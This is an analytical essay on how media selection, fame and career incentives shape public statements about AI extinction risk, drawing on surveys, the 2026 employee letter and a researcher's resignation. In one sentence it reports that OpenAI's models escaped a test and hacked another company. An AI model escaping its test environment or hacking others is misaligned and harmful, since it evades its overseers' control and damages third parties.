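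*The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yampolskiy, Yudkowsky and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, at 80% or more, much higher than the figures in surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that among researchers who answered AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so only about one in twenty was higher. A list that features these three men so prominently can't show what view is typical, though they may still be right.

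### How quotation selects for extreme views

Journalists can misrepresent a field even if they report each researcher's views accurately. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers have extreme views and 700 have moderate ones. Confident or dramatic opinions make better headlines, so the press quotes 10% of the researchers with extreme views and 1% of the moderates. It would then quote 30 researchers with extreme views and seven moderates, so 81% of those quoted would have extreme views, compared with 30% of the field.

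The effect is substantial even when the preference is milder.

| How much likelier the press is to quote an extreme researcher | Share of quoted people with extreme views |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% |
| Twice as likely | 46% |
| Five times as likely | 68% |
| Ten times as likely | 81% |

Selection of this kind makes a field look more divided, but not necessarily more worried. Suppose that half of the 300 put the risk at 90% and the other half at zero, while the moderates all say 10%. The median is 10% both among all 1,000 researchers and among the 37 the press quotes. The mean, which is more sensitive to very high answers, rises from 20.5% to about 38%, so a reader who averages the quoted numbers will think experts are nearly twice as worried as they are.

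The same process could make fame appear to predict a person's view. If researchers become famous by being quoted, 81% of the famous ones in the example have extreme views, compared with 28% of the rest, even though fame hasn't changed anyone's mind. Knowing that a researcher is famous wouldn't help us guess whether they were alarmed or dismissive, since each side gets half of the extreme quotations.

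These quoting rates are invented, and real ones would vary between outlets and over time. Editors often want one guest from each side, which could make the smaller side seem larger than it is. When concern about AI is rising, they might mainly look for people who are alarmed. Measuring the bias would require surveying a defined group of researchers and counting how often the press quotes each of them.

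Grace and colleagues conclude from their surveys that the concern prominent researchers express is widely held among AI researchers, so it isn't confined to a few selectively quoted celebrities. Famous people's warnings can therefore reflect a real concern in the field but give a poor idea of how strong it usually is.

### Which came first, the fame or the warning?

Hinton was famous among scientists long before he warned about extinction. He won the Turing Award for technical research, and most of his citations have nothing to do with AI risk. In 2023, the year he left Google, he said he had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. His scientific standing was much the same before and after he changed his mind, so it can't explain the change, though it does explain why newspapers around the world reported it.

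Yudkowsky, by contrast, was concerned about AI risk before he was well known. He has no university degree and became prominent through two decades of writing about the dangers of advanced AI. If he had concluded early on that the danger was negligible, few people outside his own circle would know of him.

Publicly warning about AI can now quickly make someone famous. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of risking human extinction in a race to build superintelligence. His posts on X received more than 170 million views within days, according to Klainerman. A study that measured media attention the following week would find that Coxon was both extremely prominent and extremely worried, but he became prominent by expressing that worry.

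Scepticism can attract attention too. LeCun was already eminent for his research, but journalists often call him for the opposing view because he bluntly dismisses extinction risk. Part of his public profile therefore comes from his opinion about risk.

To separate these effects, researchers would have to measure prominence before people take a public position. For example, they could rank AI scientists by citations in 2015 and ask the same people for their extinction estimates today. Citations earned by writing about risk would hardly affect the ranking. Müller and Bostrom's list of the most-cited authors in 2013 accidentally came close to this design, because very little highly cited AI research then concerned existential risk. Their comparison is therefore better evidence about scientific fame than a ranking by current media coverage would be.

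### Fame and accuracy in political forecasting

The best-known evidence on prominence and forecasting comes from politics, and it suggests that prominent people's forecasts do not deserve extra weight. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades and compared them with what happened. The experts whom the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues, and their forecasts were, if anything, less accurate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* notes that the experts as a group did worse than crude extrapolations from past trends.

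Tetlock's explanation resembles the selection described above. Some experts interpret almost everything through one big idea, while others combine many smaller ones and readily admit exceptions. Experts of the first kind tell clearer stories and sound more certain, which makes them better television guests, but the same habits make them slow to notice when they are wrong.

Overconfidence measurably increases forecasting error. If a commentator gives 95% to events that happen 75% of the time, their average squared error will be about 0.23, compared with about 0.19 for a colleague who says 75%.

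This finding applies only partly to AI. Tetlock's famous experts were well known for commenting on politics, whereas Hinton and LeCun first became known for research that other scientists could test. Their scientific prizes are evidence of skill at building AI rather than forecasting its effects. Tetlock's experts also made predictions that soon proved right or wrong, unlike forecasts of extinction. Some of the experts whom broadcasters liked best were surely good forecasters.

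Even if the finding applied fully, it wouldn't favour either side of the debate, because a commentator who is almost certain of doom and one who is almost certain of safety could both be overconfident. For example, correcting for this by moving each estimate halfway towards the surveyed researchers' 2023 median of 5%, on a logarithmic scale of odds, would lower an estimate of 95% to 50% and raise one of 0.1% to about 0.7%. The gap would narrow, but the first commentator would still think catastrophe about seventy times as likely as the second would.

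## Career incentives and what people say in public

Most people who speak publicly about AI extinction risk could benefit both from exaggerating it and from playing it down, so a person's job rarely explains their view. Several researchers have given up money or a position to warn about AI, which is good evidence that they mean what they say but much weaker evidence that they are right.

### How a job can affect a view

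A job can change what a person believes. An engineer whose shares will make her rich if AI succeeds may, without noticing, find reassuring arguments more convincing than she otherwise would. A job can also change what she says. She might privately put the risk at 20% but tell a journalist only that it deserves attention. And it can determine whether she speaks at all. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are worried about extinction, and 4 of them give interviews, along with 18 of the other 60. Even if nobody lies or changes their mind, only 4 of the 22 researchers the public hears from, or 18%, will be worried.

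Incentives may also change a related belief without changing the risk estimate. One justification for racing to build powerful AI, described in Fortune (2026), is that no rival would act as responsibly, so one's own company has the best chance of doing it safely. Someone who accepts this can put the risk of extinction at 25% and still feel justified in working there. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which he thought could help people justify pushing ahead (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*).

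### Pressures in each role

| Role | Reasons to overstate the risk | Reasons to understate it |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Warnings make the product sound powerful, attract safety-minded staff and may lead to rules that small rivals can't afford | Customers, investors, lawsuits and the threat of strict regulation |
| Company employees | Standing among worried colleagues, bigger budgets for safety teams, attention after resigning | Salary, shares, exit agreements, loyalty, the wish to feel good about their work |
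| Academics | Grants for safety research, press interest | Industry funding, fear of sounding unscientific, pride in the field they helped to build |
| Safety organisations | Donations, influence, the organisation's reason to exist | Credibility with officials, access to AI companies |
| Professional sceptics | Alarming stories about reckless companies attract readers | An audience and a reputation built on dismissing the danger |

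A grant may pay a few salaries, while shares in a leading AI company can make an employee rich. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that does so has to tell investors about serious risks, but it also wants them to believe it can control its product.

### The accusations and the replies

Some sceptics see AI companies' warnings as marketing meant to make their products seem all-powerful. This is plausible, since customers may assume that software capable of ending the world is also good at everyday work. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading companies, so warnings also suit its brand.

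Some evidence counts against this accusation. Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This was months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before it had a product to sell, although he would soon want money from Elon Musk, who was already worried about AI. A company that advertises how dangerous its models are may also now lose sales. Fortune (2026) describes how US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks in 2026, and how officials made OpenAI delay the full release of a model because of its capabilities.

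The 10–25% estimate from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, is similar to what researchers say anonymously. The mean in AI Impacts' 2024 survey was 18.3%, and few of the respondents could have had a leading AI company to promote. The two figures refer to different outcomes, and a warning can be both sincere and good for business, but Amodei's figure can be explained without a marketing motive.

Others suspect an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that suit it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. Yann LeCun made a similar accusation that month against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. TVW's *The AI Regulation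 Debate* (2026) quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His departure is evidence against the claim that companies invented it, but not against the claim that some companies exploit it. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's defence that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", though a company accused of self-interest would say this whether or not it was true.

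Companies' behaviour is a better test of their motives than their denials are. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophes. Most small firms would have been exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic gave it qualified support, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition is some evidence against the theory that it warned about extinction in order to get regulated. But Altman had proposed a national licensing system to the US Senate in 2023, and licences could favour established companies more than SB 1047 would have.

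The accusers have commercial interests too. Ng invests in AI start-ups, and in 2023 LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. LeCun has since left Meta and still dismisses the danger, so his employer probably wasn't the main reason for his view. But his new company is developing an alternative to language models, which gives him a new commercial reason to say that language models will never be powerful enough to threaten anyone.

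Critics say that safety researchers' jobs depend on other people believing the risk is high. The researchers usually reply that a talented engineer who wants money or fame has better options than a safety charity. That reply is weaker for safety teams inside AI companies, where pay is high. It also doesn't address the standing a researcher might lose among colleagues by deciding that the danger was negligible. But people who already worry about the risk are more likely to enter the field, so researchers' estimates could be high even without pressure from the job.

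The opposite accusation is that companies play down the danger for profit, as tobacco companies did with cancer. Coxon's account supports it. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. The American Bazaar mentions Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI reportedly frustrated that the company was becoming more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. He was an economic researcher, so his complaint is at most indirect evidence about extinction.

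AI company leaders seem more willing to acknowledge the danger than to accept limits on their work. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* compares two letters from 2023. Musk was the only AI company leader to sign the March letter, which called for a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement on extinction risk, which didn't call for any restrictions. A profit motive could explain this, but so could honest doubt about whether a pause would help.

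### When an incentive story explains nothing

In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, MIRI staff gave an average risk estimate of 80%, and OpenAI staff gave 21%. Career incentives don't explain this difference, because a cynic could have used them to explain the opposite result too. Given the actual estimates, a cynic could say that MIRI's staff want to alarm donors and OpenAI's want to reassure investors. If the numbers had been reversed, the cynic could have said that OpenAI's staff were advertising their product and MIRI's were trying to look respectable.

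Suppose an executive is equally likely to speak from self-interest or from conviction, and that executives who speak from conviction warn about extinction half the time. If self-interest would also produce a warning half the time, the chance that an executive who gives one is speaking from self-interest stays at 50%. If self-interest would produce a warning 80% of the time, a warning raises that chance to about 62%, but a denial must then lower it to about 29%. A critic who attributes both warnings and denials to money has not accounted for that decrease.

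Each accusation becomes useful when it implies a prediction that could fail. If warnings are marketing, insiders should be calmer in private than in public, and if companies play the risk down, insiders should be more worried in private. If leaders want regulatory capture, they should support rules that hurt their rivals more than their own companies. The best available evidence on these predictions comes from cases in which people lost something by speaking or their circumstances changed.

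### Hinton and OpenAI's exit terms

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. By then he had begun to expect smarter-than-human AI much sooner than before, so his salary had not stopped him from becoming worried. By his own account, the job mainly limited what he said. But he gave up little by leaving, since he was past the usual retirement age and Google had bought his company a decade earlier.

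In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then dropped the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his equity.

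This is the clearest evidence that incentives reduced public criticism. It doesn't show how many people stayed silent or what they would have said, because the terms covered every kind of criticism, from safety to office politics.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raise concerns about risk, and to let staff report dangers anonymously to boards and regulators. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. They may well have feared retaliation, but a letter about retaliation tends to attract people who fear it, so four signatures can't show how common the fear was.

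Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of very powerful AI, resigned the same spring. He criticized the company publicly as he left, saying he had disagreed with its leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", according to The American Bazaar. He went on to lead safety research at Anthropic, a direct competitor, so a cynic could also attribute the criticism to commercial rivalry.

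### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development.

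The letter doesn't mention extinction or call for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praises this because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. It also means nobody can convert the signatures into estimates of the risk. In the public comments, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely but the risk of catastrophic ones was high enough to take seriously.

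The letter is hard to reconcile with the theory that AI companies keep all their worried staff quiet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. Some Anthropic employees may even have felt pressure to sign because their chief executive's name was near the top of the list.

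akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatory list, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, gives the employers of the first 1,134 signatories. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Google and Meta are far larger, so a much smaller share of their staff signed. Their employees may have been less concerned or less free to speak, but both companies also employ tens of thousands of people whose work has nothing to do with advanced AI.

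Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) kept their names off the public list. Some of them worked at Anthropic and are unlikely to have feared their current employer, although they may have worried about online abuse or future employers. If a quarter of people prefer anonymity even when their bosses agree with them, many more probably avoid signing named statements on more controversial questions.

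Three people who signed *A Right to Warn* under their own names, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also appear on the 2026 list. Saunders and Ziegler had worked at OpenAI and by then were at Anthropic. Their public concern lasted through a change of employer, so neither company seems to have created it. But worried people may look for employers that let them speak publicly.

The letter could still have a commercial motive, because an agreed slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed the letter but warned in his comment that many proposals for a slowdown concentrate power in a few hands. The signatories themselves say that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma,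 in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If that is right, a company's decision to keep building AI is poor evidence that its staff don't believe their own warnings.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. According to Mills, he had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could profit if dramatic warnings make AI companies look more valuable. But he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to raise its share price.

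Coxon may also have wanted attention, but he could hardly have counted on his posts spreading so widely. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had given much the same warning before without it spreading this way. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, which someone who only wanted publicity would probably have left out.

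Sincerity is therefore the best explanation, though Coxon's account doesn't show that leaving changed his beliefs. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he joined OpenAI in 2023 and gradually became worried about superintelligence. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it more open about safety, and later raised his concerns with his managers. He also signed the cautious July letter, and six weeks later he was publicly accusing both companies of irresponsibility. Resigning seems mainly to have made him blunter, but the hacking incidents that summer had also alarmed him, so the resignation alone doesn't explain his change in tone. Kokotajlo, who met him before he left and told him that quitting was the right decision, may also have influenced him.

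Coxon also claimed that his colleagues in AI development sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes his estimate as above 10% "within the next decade". That period ends around 2036, about six years after Coxon's, so Hubinger didn't say how likely he considered extinction by 2030. He also works on safety, where concern is especially common. His statement still shows that an Anthropic employee can publish a high estimate under his own name.

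Some employees resign for reasons other than extinction risk. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier, wrote that the "world is in peril" from several connected crises, including bioterrorism. According to Global News, he wanted to pursue a degree in poetry. Employees who stay because they think the danger is small rarely announce it, so the number of public resignations is a poor measure of what most of the workforce believes.

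### Amodei, Zuckerberg and the New York hearing

Four days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its competitors did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

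Admitting outside evaluators is risky because they might find something embarrassing, so the essay is better evidence of sincerity than a general warning would be. But the biggest sacrifice, going slower, depended on other companies doing the same. Amodei may also have been responding to Coxon's criticism, or trying to protect Anthropic's reputation before it sells shares. He had already signed the July letter, so the criticism is unlikely to have been his only reason.

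Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he suggested that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and noted that Meta had held back one of its own models. A company trying to catch up has an obvious reason to oppose a slowdown that would keep it behind. But the delay fits less well with the idea that Meta puts profit before safety, and Zuckerberg may believe that each company can handle its own risks. He and Amodei disagreed about policy, and neither gave a probability of extinction in this exchange, so their estimates could be the same.

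In October the New York City Council tried to get company representatives to discuss the risk under oath. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, concluded that none of the four company witnesses could quantify the risk of something cataclysmic. Coxon testified at the same hearing that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction.

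The witnesses' caution fits the theory that companies play down the danger, especially since Amodei has given a figure in public. But a lawyer would advise any witness not to guess under oath, and a witness may believe, as Arvind Narayanan does, that nobody can calculate such a number. The choice of witnesses also affected what the public heard. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that Menin, whose council was considering a package of AI safety bills, had urged whistleblowers to testify and asked Coxon to appear.

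### Anonymous surveys and named statements

An anonymous survey lets people give unpopular answers without risking their jobs. It can also reach people journalists wouldn't interview. But it can't remove biases that respondents don't notice in themselves, and readers can't check what a particular respondent knows or whether they said something different before.

Named statements allow those checks, and they sometimes show what a person was willing to give up. But they are a selective sample, because people choose whether to make them and journalists choose which to report. Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private can't be checked either, because he didn't name the executives.

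The large surveys of AI researchers show little sign that working for a company makes people much less worried, but they include few employees of the leading AI companies, who have the largest financial stake. Academics are also an imperfect comparison group, because they may hope for industry jobs or grants.

### Two tests

Researchers could test whether jobs change beliefs by confidentially surveying the same people before and after they change employers. The surveys would need to start well before the move, because people often leave a job after changing their minds. Researchers would also need to compare people who leave with similar people who stay. Suppose the average estimate of extinction risk rises from 10% to 14% among people who leave AI companies and from 10% to 13% among those who stay. Leaving could then explain only one of the four points, because news about AI probably raised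 both groups' estimates.

A second study could measure the effect on speech by telling a random half of a group of company researchers that their names would appear beside their answers, and promising the other half anonymity. To reliably detect a drop from 50% to 40% in the share giving at least a 10% chance of extinction, it would need about 385 answers in each half, which means inviting about 7,700 people at a 10% response rate. Some would refuse once they learned that their names would appear. The investigators should record refusals separately, because a higher refusal rate in the named group would show that publicity keeps people from speaking.

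Respondents may not trust a promise of anonymity, but a list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own opinion. Half of them see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of the second group agree with the added statement. If only 25% agree when asked directly, about 15% are hiding their view.

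Together, the two tests could separate the effects of a job. In the earlier example, 18% of the researchers who spoke in public were worried. The table shows the other results to expect if only one effect produced that 18%, assuming that everyone answers and that 40% of the researchers would be worried if they worked elsewhere.

| Effect of the job | Worried in a confidential survey | Worried in a survey that publishes names | Worried in a confidential survey after leaving |
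|---|---|---|---|
| It changes what people believe | 18% | 18% | 40% |
| It changes what they say | 40% | 18% | 40% |
| It changes who speaks | 40% | 40% | 40% |

No published study appears to have run either test on estimates of AI extinction risk. AI Impacts has randomly varied its question wording and the logos on its invitations, but not whether respondents' names would be public. Its 2022 follow-up of earlier respondents could support a small version of the job-change test if the team added each person's employer at both dates. LEAP's monthly surveys of the same experts could support a better version, because some of the experts will change jobs while the panel runs. LEAP would have to ask them the same question about extinction before and after they move.
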